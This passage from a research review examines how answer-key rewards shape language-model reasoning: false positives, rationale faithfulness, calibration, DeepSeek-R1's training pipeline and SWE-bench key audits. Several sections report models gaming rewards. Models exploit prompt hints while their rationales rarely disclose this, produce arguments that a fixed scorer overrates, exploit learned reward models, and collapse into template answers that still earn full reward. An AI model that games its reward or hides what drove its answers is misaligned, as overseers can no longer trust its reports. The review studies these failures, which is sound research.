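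The two model judges in the study by Rao and colleagues made the opposite mistake. DS-R1-Qwen-32B flagged about half as many false positives as the human experts, and Qwen2.5-72B-IT about a quarter. If these ratios held for the solutions in the study by Mang and colleagues, where the human figure was 35%, model judges could have given figures anywhere from about 9% to 45%. A percentage from a model judge therefore means little unless the judge has been compared with people on the same kind of solutions.

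The human labels are also imperfect. The annotators worked from Gemini's draft list of error types and could use search engines and language models, which probably made them more accurate but less independent of the model they were checking. They also discarded four problems that were too difficult or had solutions they could not confidently interpret, and a fifth that required a missing diagram.

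### Does training on answers improve the reasoning?

A high rate of false positives after training doesn't mean that the training caused them. Wen and colleagues argue that answer-only rewards also increase the share of sound reasoning. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, is a stricter version of pass@k that counts a problem as solved only if at least one of $k$ samples has both a correct answer and sound reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for a rationale.)

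The lucky-pass formula helps explain why they could be right. With the gold reward, the average reward on a problem is $p$. A sound sample receives 1, which is $(1-a)(1-e)$ above this average. An unsound sample receives $e$ on average, which is $a(1-e)$ below it. As long as unsound samples sometimes fail, training favours sound reasoning without checking it.

Training also favours unsound rationales that happen to reach the correct answer, because they receive the same reward as sound ones. In the earlier dog example, sound and unsound rationales for "bark" grew at the same rate. After two updates, sound reasoning had more than doubled across all samples, but a third of the correct answers had unsound rationales both before and after. Sound reasoning can therefore become more common while the false-positive rate among the rationales that a filter keeps stays constant.

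Mang and colleagues use Verified Pass@N, which also requires a correct answer with sound reasoning. For the model with the gold reward, ordinary pass@1024 on AIME 2024 was 57.9%, but the verified figure was only 26.7%. This gap shows how much ordinary pass@k overstates the model's ability. It doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, whose claim is about how training changes a model, because Mang and colleagues mainly compare two models that had both been through training.

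The judge's errors also affect both measures, especially when $k$ is large. Gemini missed 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators considered unsound, or 3%. If a model produces 100 unsound solutions with the right answer to one problem and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 95% chance that the judge accepts at least one. As with the answer key, more samples make it more likely that an unsound solution passes. A lenient judge could also rate better presentation as better reasoning, which would exaggerate the benefits of training. The strongest support for Wen and colleagues' conclusion would come from human readers comparing solutions from the same model before and after training, without knowing which version produced them.

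### Medical multiple-choice questions

In medicine, answers are easy to guess, but the reasoning matters to the people who rely on it. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe a 32-billion-parameter medical model from the company TachyHealth. They fine-tuned Qwen3 32B on worked medical examples, then trained it with GRPO on multiple-choice questions. They added rewards for format, length and repetition to the gold reward, but none of these checked the medical reasoning.

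Adly and colleagues observed that the model could choose the right letter after completely illogical or factually wrong reasoning, but they don't say how often this happened. The final model scored 87.1% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. If unsound reasoning amounts to a random guess among four options, the formula estimates that about 5% of the correct answers came from unsound reasoning. If the model can rule out two of the options without understanding the case, the share rises to about 15%. On MedMCQA, where the model scored 71.9%, the corresponding shares are 13% and 39%. These are rough estimates, but they show that a model can score high despite a fair amount of bad reasoning when the options are easy to narrow down.

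Adly and colleagues partly blame GRPO, which treats all routes to a correct answer alike, and suggest that PPO could do better if combined with a reward model that scores each step. Any improvement would have to come from the reward model, since Mang and colleagues trained their model on final answers with PPO and still found many false positives.

### The effect on confidence

If a model trains only on its accepted samples, it never sees an example of a mistake. This could make it overconfident. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EPICAR*, tested this by asking models whether their own answers were correct and measuring the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They sorted the answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by this confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

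$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, and $\operatorname{acc}$ and $\operatorname{conf}$ are the average accuracy and confidence in a group. A model that is 90% confident in a group of answers of which 60% are correct has an error of 0.3 on that group.

The paper's own method, EpiCaR, also uses the rejected samples. The model still learns to imitate only its correct solutions, but it also learns to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a solution is correct. The table shows results on MATH.

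| Model | Accuracy, original → STaR | ECE, original | ECE, STaR | ECE, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

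Yeom and colleagues write that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost", but the table doesn't support this. Calibration became much worse in only one of the six models, Qwen-3-4B, and changed little in the others. On GSM8K, STaR reduced the same model's calibration error from 0.364 to 0.099. STaR also barely changed the Llama models' accuracy, so they are a weak test of how successful training affects confidence.

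EpiCaR had a lower calibration error than STaR in four of the six models. The improvement in Llama-3-3B is weak evidence of better calibration, because a model that is right only 8.6% of the time can have a low error by expressing little confidence in anything. A better test is how often a model gives a correct answer more confidence than a wrong one when the two are picked at random. Chance is 50%, and Llama-3-3B scored 56.8% after EpiCaR and 56.2% after STaR. The larger Qwen models improved more, from 76.5% after STaR to 83.5% after EpiCaR for Qwen-3-4B, and from 71.0% to 79.7% for Qwen-3-8B.

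EpiCaR gets its "yes" and "no" labels from the answer key, so, like the filter, it can't detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer. If a solution reaches the right answer by luck, the model learns both to imitate it and to express confidence in it. The calibration results therefore show how well a model's confidence matches the correctness of its final answers, not whether it can recognize bad reasoning.

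### Rewards for the reasoning itself

The obvious remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on individual steps with feedback on final answers for math word problems. Adly and colleagues cite this work as showing that step-level feedback cut reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%, while final-answer performance stayed about the same.

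Rao and colleagues use a check that requires fewer resources in PACE, a training method with only two or three attempts per problem. If the initial attempts fail, the model receives its failed solution and the correct answer, and writes a corrected version. A program then removes the final answer and tests whether the model reaches it again from the remaining steps. This resembles STaR's rationalization with an extra filter. The filter would reject the rationale that described an airport and concluded "train station", but it would accept many circular rationales, because their steps already point to the answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, PACE raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 22.2%, compared with 20.7% for a method that picked from 16 attempts. Picking from two attempts gave 21.7%, so most of the advantage may come from using fewer attempts.

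Mang and colleagues went further and replaced the gold reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem, with points for things like checking conditions and justifying each step. It then scored sample solutions against these rubrics, and a smaller model learned to predict the scores. The smaller model's predictions were the reward during training. The answer key affected training only indirectly, because Mang and colleagues had removed problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with it.

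According to Gemini's judgments, Verified Pass@1024 on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% with the gold reward to 62.6% with the rubric reward, and the number of Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions having more chances for small slips. Their counts exclude solutions that Gemini had given full marks, because a rubric reward could not have corrected those, so the 71% drop covers only errors that the rubrics were able to catch.

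The improvement is smaller in the human labels. Among the correct answers, the annotators judged 37.7% unsound with the gold reward and 33.5% with the rubric reward, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In this sample, the rubric reward mainly helped the model solve more problems properly, raising the number of sound solutions from 251 to 304, while the number of unsound ones hardly changed, from 152 to 153. However, the sample had only four attempts per problem, so it can't directly test the result for 1,024 attempts.

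It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the rubrics. Gemini wrote them, scored the training examples and judged the results, so the smaller model may have benefited from Gemini's mathematical ability rather than from the rubrics themselves. Mang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a comparison with direct scoring by Gemini would have been too expensive. They checked whether Gemini's judgments favoured either model and found that it agreed with the annotators about equally often for both (88.4% and 87.9%).

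A more general objection is that a model may learn to write reasoning that scores well whether or not it is sound. Of the solutions to which the learned scorer gave the full ten points, 17.6% were false positives, so a model could earn a perfect reward for unsound work. The scorer also stays fixed while the model changes, so the model can learn to produce arguments that the scorer overrates. Mang and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people.

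This could happen even with a perfect grader. The answer to one AIME problem in the study is 809, which the model listed among its likely answers without any working. With the gold reward, the model can jump straight to 809, and a careful reader will notice the gap. A rubric reward encourages it to fill the gap with a valid derivation. If the model learns to solve the problem that way, its reasoning has improved. But it may still get the number from memory and add the derivation because the grader rewards it. The rationale would then be sound but unfaithful, and checking its steps would not reveal this.

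## Experiments that test whether the written reasoning matters

A rationale is sound if its steps are valid and support the final answer, and faithful if it states what led the model to that answer. To test faithfulness, some researchers change the prompt or the rationale and see how the answer changes. Others change the rationales in the training data and measure the effect on accuracy.

### Hints in the prompt

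One test of faithfulness adds a hint to a multiple-choice question and checks whether the rationale mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put misleading hints into prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The hints shifted the models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, but the rationales did not mention them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes this work and a larger test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025).

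Chen and colleagues put six kinds of hint into questions from GPQA and MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rationale mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. The rationales that left out the hint were longer than the others, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

Training with answer-based rewards raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When the training led models to exploit hints for reward, fewer than 2% of the rationales disclosed this. An answer check gives the same reward whether or not the text mentions the hint, so it doesn't directly reward disclosure.

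Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, asking each of 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures for the first two models don't hold for reasoning models in general. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them.

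The percentages depend on the scoring method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. In a similar test, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. This suggests that training for reasoning can make models more likely to disclose a cue's influence, although answer-based rewards are not the only difference between the two models.

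Hint tests cover only one part of faithfulness. A rationale that omits the hint may still affect the answer, for example if the model uses the rationale to check the suggested option. A model that mentions every hint may still misdescribe how it answers questions without one.

### Rationalization and the deleted hint

STaR's rationalization step deletes the hint after the model writes its rationale, and the resulting text is unfaithful by the standard of these tests. A rationale that cited the hint would make no sense after the deletion, so the useful examples reach the answer without mentioning the hint. On CommonsenseQA, these examples made up about a tenth of the final training set.

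Training on such text could plausibly teach a model to leave out what determined its answer, but none of these hint tests used a model trained with STaR. In a related test, Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. According to Young, the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. STaR's hints are helpful unless the answer key is wrong.

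Deleting the hint is not harmful in itself. For a question $x$ with reference answer $y$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a rationale $r$ given the answer:

$$p(r\mid x,y)=\frac{p(r\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,r)}{p(y\mid x)}.$$

This is also the distribution of rationales that the ordinary filter would keep if the model made very many random attempts without a hint. A prompt with a hint only approximates this distribution, so rationalization is not simply a fast way to find rare successes. The factor $p(y\mid x,r)$, the probability that the model reaches $y$ from the rationale without the hint, can be tiny for a hinted rationale because the model can copy the answer from the prompt.

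Zelikman and colleagues observed this copying and called it "hint short-cutting". In some runs, they left hints visible in part of the training data to preserve the model's ability to rationalize. GPT-J apparently learned that the final answer always matched the hint. This would explain the rationale about Billy, in which the reasoning supported the airport but the final answer was "train station", the hinted option.

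The filter accepts this example. Once the program deletes the hint, the example trains the model to argue for one option and choose another. An extra check like the one in Rao and colleagues' PACE method could catch such examples.

Zelikman and colleagues do not report how often short-cutting happened. Rationalization still raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, so justifications written after the fact can be useful training text.

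### Cutting the rationale short

A more direct test is to cut off the rationale partway and make the model answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure how much the answer depends on the text in this way. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ rationale tokens. The causal importance of the reasoning is

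$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1 bit. If "bark" has a probability of 0.95 from the first token of the rationale to the last, CIR is 0. If the probability stays at 0.20 for the first 90% of the rationale and then jumps to 0.95, CIR is about 0.43.

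Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer-based rewards on 40 reasoning tasks. CIR fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. When CIR is close to zero, the model's answer is in effect fixed before it starts writing. Training the model to answer these tasks directly, without a rationale, raised accuracy about as much as training with one. CIR increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, perhaps because the model couldn't solve those tasks without intermediate steps.

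They also asked GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer from the rationale, once with the question and once without it. If the two guesses agree, the rationale counts as sufficient. Sufficiency fell on 17 tasks. This measure is lenient because it compares the guesses only with each other, and both could differ from the trained model's answer.

Both measures improved when Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small set of good rationales before reinforcement learning. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, and accuracy then matched that of ordinary training. On these tasks, a model can therefore reach the same accuracy whether or not its answers depend on its written reasoning.

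Two other papers report that faithfulness declined under answer-based rewards, though they use the term partly to mean soundness. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), GRPO made unsupported steps worse in small models' rationales that ended in correct answers. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that consistency between reasoning and answer generally fell during training of vision-language models. Rewarding only correct answers with consistent reasoning did not reliably fix this, because training could collapse onto shortcuts.

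### Rationales from the wrong maze

Training on good rationales could still make a model accurate even if the model ignores its rationale at test time. People who use answer-key filtering often assume something like this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which trains a model to reason in Greek, adopts STaR's filter on the grounds that "a wrong trace teaches wrong reasoning".

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested the effect of irrelevant reasoning on small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. The rationales were records of A*, a classic search algorithm. A* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

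$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start to cell $n$ and $h(n)$ is the horizontal plus vertical distance from there to the goal. Each line of the record adds a cell to the list of candidates or marks one as explored. Because the rules are exact, a program can replay a record and check every step, which is impossible for ordinary prose.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained one group of models on 500,000 mazes, each with its correct record and path. For another group, they shuffled the records so that each maze kept its own path but had a different maze's record. The table shows results for two types of training maze. Wilson mazes have no loops, and open mazes have randomly placed walls. The caves in the fourth column come from a random walk and appeared in neither training set.

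| Training mazes | Training text | Correct paths, same type of maze | Correct paths, caves | Valid records among correct answers, same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Path only | 10.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Wilson | Correct records | 79.9% | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| Wilson | Shuffled records | 83.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Open | Correct records | 56.2% | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Open | Shuffled records | 89.1% | 95.4% | 0% |

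An answer-key filter would accept every example in these datasets, because all the paths are correct. The shuffled records were useless as reasoning about the mazes they were paired with, yet models trained on them matched or beat models trained on correct records. Both did far better than models trained on the path alone. Fine-tuning the pretrained Qwen3-8B gave largely similar results.

It isn't clear why an irrelevant record helps. The extra tokens may let the model do computation that doesn't appear in the text, but the experiment doesn't test this. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than meaning. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 mazes, shuffling some of the records lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. STaR's filter also produces a mixture of sound and unsound rationales, so the partly shuffled sets are a better comparison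 than the fully shuffled ones.

This may help to explain why bad reasoning did harm in STaR's addition experiments, where sampling at high temperatures made the written working meaningless and the model stopped improving. The supervision also differed, because the maze models received a correct path for every training problem, regardless of what the record contained. In STaR without hints, a correct answer enters the training set only if the model finds it, and a model that has learned meaningless working may find fewer correct answers.

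Training on valid reasoning doesn't guarantee valid reasoning in the output either. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models only on valid solutions to synthetic word problems. The share of correct answers with invalid reasoning was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on problems with 23. The models also copied the style of their training solutions. A model trained on solutions that calculated every quantity in the problem, needed or not, avoided unnecessary steps in only 40% of its solutions to 15-operation problems, compared with 99.9% after standard training.

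Reinforcement learning with correct answers did not reliably fix the maze models' reasoning. GRPO raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records of open mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records among its correct answers fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corresponding Wilson model gained about 10 points in accuracy, and its validity stayed near 98%.

### Rationales with wrong answers

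The maze experiment paired irrelevant reasoning with correct answers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions with wrong answers, which an answer-key filter would discard. They had a larger model write 64 solutions to each training problem, then built one training set from the solutions with correct answers and another from those with wrong answers. A third set contained human-written solutions.

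On MATH, both model-written sets gave better results than the human one. Gemma-2-2B reached 17% and Llama-3.1-8B 19% with human solutions, while both reached 23% with model-written ones. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because text from a similar model is closer to what the student would write, and because a solution with a wrong answer often contains many valid steps. Human solutions worked better after a language model had paraphrased them, which supports the first explanation. Singh and colleagues gave the same explanation when model-written solutions beat human ones in their experiments with ReST-EM.

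Correct answers made a large difference on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. Three models that solved almost none of the puzzles before training solved 16% to 21% after training on wrong-answer solutions and 34% to 38% after training on correct ones. The wrong solutions followed the puzzle's rules but never showed a successful search.

*Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found that correctness had a much smaller effect with long rationales. In mathematics, models trained only on rationales with wrong answers improved 94.7% as much as models trained on correct ones. The average difference was also very small on tests of general reasoning, science and programming.

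Filtering may even make results worse by removing hard problems. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compared about 1,000 unfiltered rationales with the 421 that ended in correct answers. The unfiltered set gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, against 43.3% for the filtered set, and 53.3% against 33.3% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. The filter had removed mostly long, exploratory attempts at difficult problems. But the unfiltered set was also more than twice as large, and the gap on AIME is two problems out of 30, so this is weak evidence against filtering.

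Correct reasoning may also be poor training text if its form doesn't suit the model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) fine-tuned four models on different rationales for questions about time. DeepSeek-R1 rationales with correct final answers worked best for three of the four models. The worst results came from deliberately incorrect rationales and from algorithm-generated rationales whose steps were verifiably correct.

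These experiments suggest that a solution's final answer is a poor guide to whether it is good training text. The filter discards many useful steps and keeps unsound ones. The experiments don't show that all reasoning is equally useful, because a capable model's wrong solution may contain one mistake after many valid steps. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer's earlier finding that language models tolerate many isolated mistakes in training data but few logical errors that spoil all the later steps.

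The results are also weaker evidence about STaR than about learning from a teacher, whose rationales add ability from outside the model even when their final answers are wrong.

### Weak supervision and the starting model

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about sound reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with GRPO on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and weakened the supervision by using very few examples, wrong labels or rewards that didn't use the answer key. For each model, they kept only problems it solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. This selection used the answer key, so even runs on eight problems or with a majority-vote reward depended on a larger set of reference answers.

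In the runs on few examples, they recorded the saturation step, the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its maximum. The table shows results after training on eight problems, including the accuracy gain up to that step on one test from the same domain.

| Domain and test | Model | Saturation step | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
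| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 |
| Graphs, Quantum Lock | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 |

A gain of almost 30 points from eight problems fits the elicitation reading, because eight answers can't contain much mathematics. Rahman and colleagues conclude that models that saturate slowly learn general patterns, while those that saturate quickly memorize the training problems. The mathematics and science results support this, but on Quantum Lock the Llama model saturated much earlier than Qwen and gained slightly more. On the other graph task, Largest Island, Llama gained 1.8 points and Qwen gained 19.8.

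In the runs with wrong labels, the model's own most frequent wrong answer replaced some of the reference answers. In most settings, test accuracy changed little with up to 30% wrong labels. The Qwen models tolerated up to 70% in mathematics and science, but Qwen on graph puzzles and Llama in mathematics and science got worse at 50%. In mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast at every error rate, so the model could fit wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

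Majority voting improved only the math-specialized Qwen model, in mathematics and science. Using the model's certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting. In one majority-vote run on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while, then began answering 0 to every question. The reasoning before the answer could still be correct. For a problem about dissolving sugar in water, the model calculated 68.4 grams, then answered 0. For another, it derived the maximum speed of a wheel as $\tau_0/k$, the driving torque divided by a friction constant, and again answered 0.

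The collapsed runs that Shafayat and colleagues described earned full reward in the same way, but the text before their template answer was nearly random. Here the text coherently solved the problem, though the model no longer used the result. Comparing these responses with the answer key would have given them a reward of 0, despite their sound working.

### Whether sound reasoning makes training work

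To explain why some models coped with weak supervision, Rahman and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to check whether each response's steps supported its final answer, right or wrong. They call this property "reasoning faithfulness", but it is closer to soundness, because o3 checked only the text, which can't show what led the model to its answer. In mathematics, Llama's correct answers had supporting reasoning much less often than Qwen's, although Llama's responses were more varied.

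The evidence that this property predicts success is fairly thin. Each measurement used 16 responses to each of eight problems. In science, nearly all the correct answers had supporting reasoning whichever model wrote them, and on graph puzzles the Qwen and Llama models had similar rates. Rahman and colleagues could separate the models there only with a combined measure, the diversity of the responses whose reasoning supported the answer. They sort responses into $K$ groups by method and calculate

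$$\mathrm{Div}=\frac{e^{H}-1}{K-1},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the group sizes. If a model uses two methods equally often, the score is 1, the same as for sixteen methods used equally often. The formula therefore measures how evenly a model uses its methods, and doesn't show which model explores "the widest range of faithful reasoning paths", as the paper puts it.

Their next experiment is more convincing because it changes the model before the reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems. One version learned long reasoning traces followed by a written solution, and the other learned only the solution, which still contained worked steps. They repeated the comparison after extra pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The table shows what the reinforcement learning then added.

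| Starting point | Eight examples | Majority vote | 70% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Reasoning traces | Modest gain | Modest gain | No clear gain |
| Extra pretraining, solutions only | No clear gain | No clear gain | Modest gain |
| Extra pretraining, reasoning traces | Largest gain | Largest gain | Largest gain |

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces also increased the share of responses whose steps supported the answer, and the training reward took longer to saturate. Rahman and colleagues infer that sound reasoning lets a model learn from weak supervision. Yu and colleagues similarly found that a little fine-tuning on good rationales makes the written reasoning matter more during later training.

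But as well as differing in soundness, the traces were much longer than the solutions, at about 1 billion tokens compared with 0.27 billion, and they showed the model a different way of working. Rahman and colleagues had also filtered the traces so that all of them ended in correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that long reasoning traces help, but not that the traces have to be sound or that the filter was necessary. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, fine-tuning on traces with wrong answers helped nearly as much, though no reinforcement learning followed.

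The maze experiment is a partial counterexample. Valmeekam and colleagues applied GRPO to the Wilson model trained on shuffled records. Its accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5%, but none of its records became valid. The model trained on correct records reached only 89.6%. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't require the model to produce valid reasoning beforehand in order to succeed there. However, those runs used correct rewards and 10,000 new problems, so they don't show what would happen with eight examples or mostly wrong labels.

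Sound reasoning may matter more when supervision is weak. A model trained on many correct answers can learn to solve a task whatever its written reasoning contains. When there are only a few, a habit of working through the steps could help the model solve new problems, which memorized answers can't do. To test this, one could fine-tune Llama on traces of the same length that have wrong answers or belong to other problems, then repeat Rahman and colleagues' runs.

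## Reports from large training runs and audits of published keys

Most of the experiments so far used models small enough that researchers could train them several times, changing one thing each time. Companies that train the largest models seldom publish such comparisons, but some describe what they did, and a few organisations have checked published answer keys for mistakes. These sources show how large-scale training uses a key and how reliable keys are, but not what would have happened with a different key or no key.

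*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the fullest accounts of a large training run. The model is old now, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls its recipe the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model, and notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed it.

### Where DeepSeek's answers came from

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero. It applied GRPO directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. The reward was the gold reward plus an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large runs. *DeepSeek-R1* lists these reasoning questions for reinforcement learning:

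| Questions | Number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exams and competitions | 26,000 | Match with a reference answer |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Hidden tests |
| Bug fixes from GitHub | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Science, multiple choice | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check of an option or a number |

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. The science questions have four to eight options, so 16 random guesses would earn at least one reward 99% of the time with four options and 88% of the time with eight.

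The programming tests took more work, because contest websites don't publish theirs. For 7,655 contest problems, an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote programs that generate test cases. DeepSeek then filtered the cases using existing submissions already labeled correct or incorrect. It removed cases that gave wrong results for correct submissions, then selected cases that exposed incorrect ones. Tests selected this way may miss mistakes that none of those submissions contained.

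R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Each step used 512 attempts, so the model received about 5.3 million verdicts. At one bit each, they carry at most two thirds of a megabyte. The published figures are not fully consistent, because 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, over 1.6 passes through the data, imply a set of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the number in the table.

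*DeepSeek-R1* calls this training "self-evolution", much as Zelikman and colleagues called STaR self-improvement. But its conclusion attributes the result to hard questions, a reliable verifier, enough computing power and the potential of the pretrained model. That potential also came partly from outside, since the pretraining data included a large amount of mathematical and programming text, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

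### What DeepSeek's filters kept

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To build a more usable model, DeepSeek sampled several rationales from R1-Zero for each of several thousand questions and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some rationales in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on this "cold-start" set of thousands of examples. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the number as over 100,000.)

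After another round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to build a larger training set from the new model's responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged responses against the reference answer when a fixed rule could not compare the answers. DeepSeek instructed it to consider the reasoning as well as the conclusion, but defined only two grades, one for responses without any errors and one for responses with major errors, so a response with a small error fits neither.

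DeepSeek then removed responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. These rules make the text easier to read, but none tests whether a reasoning step is valid. About 600,000 reasoning samples remained, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other tasks. The dataset description doesn't give the number of attempts per question or the share that failed, so readers can't estimate how many accepted solutions reached the right answer by luck.

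The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that *DeepSeek-R1* reports at each stage. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares general responses with those of another model.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| Cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 94.2 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| First reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
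| Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| Final model | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

A few thousand rationales brought the base model to 59.0% on AIME, compared with 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training. The rationales came from R1-Zero and passed on what it had learned from millions of answer-key verdicts, so the result is weaker evidence for elicitation than the small number of rationales suggests.

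The mathematics scores changed very little after the rejection-sampling stage. AIME rose by about one problem out of 30, and MATH-500 fell by half a point. Most of the filtered model's mathematical ability was already there after reinforcement learning. But this stage also added the 200,000 other samples, and DeepSeek published no version trained on unfiltered responses, so the table doesn't show the effect of the filter alone.

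The rewriting also matters for faithfulness, because once an annotator or another model has edited a rationale, the text is no longer what the model wrote while working out its answer. DeepSeek acknowledges that the vivid reasoning style mainly reflects the company's own engineering and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

### Errors in published keys

DeepSeek's bug-fixing questions resemble those of SWE-bench, a benchmark that takes resolved issues from public Python projects and checks a model's fix with the projects' own tests. Repeated audits of SWE-bench and its successors show how hard it is to make an answer key from tests.

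The first version of SWE-bench, from 2023, had many faulty tasks. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of its tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of these 500 tasks, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks (59.4%). The audit covered difficult tasks rather than a random sample, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower, though the 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of it.

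The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that accepted only one implementation. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the task description, so a correct fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

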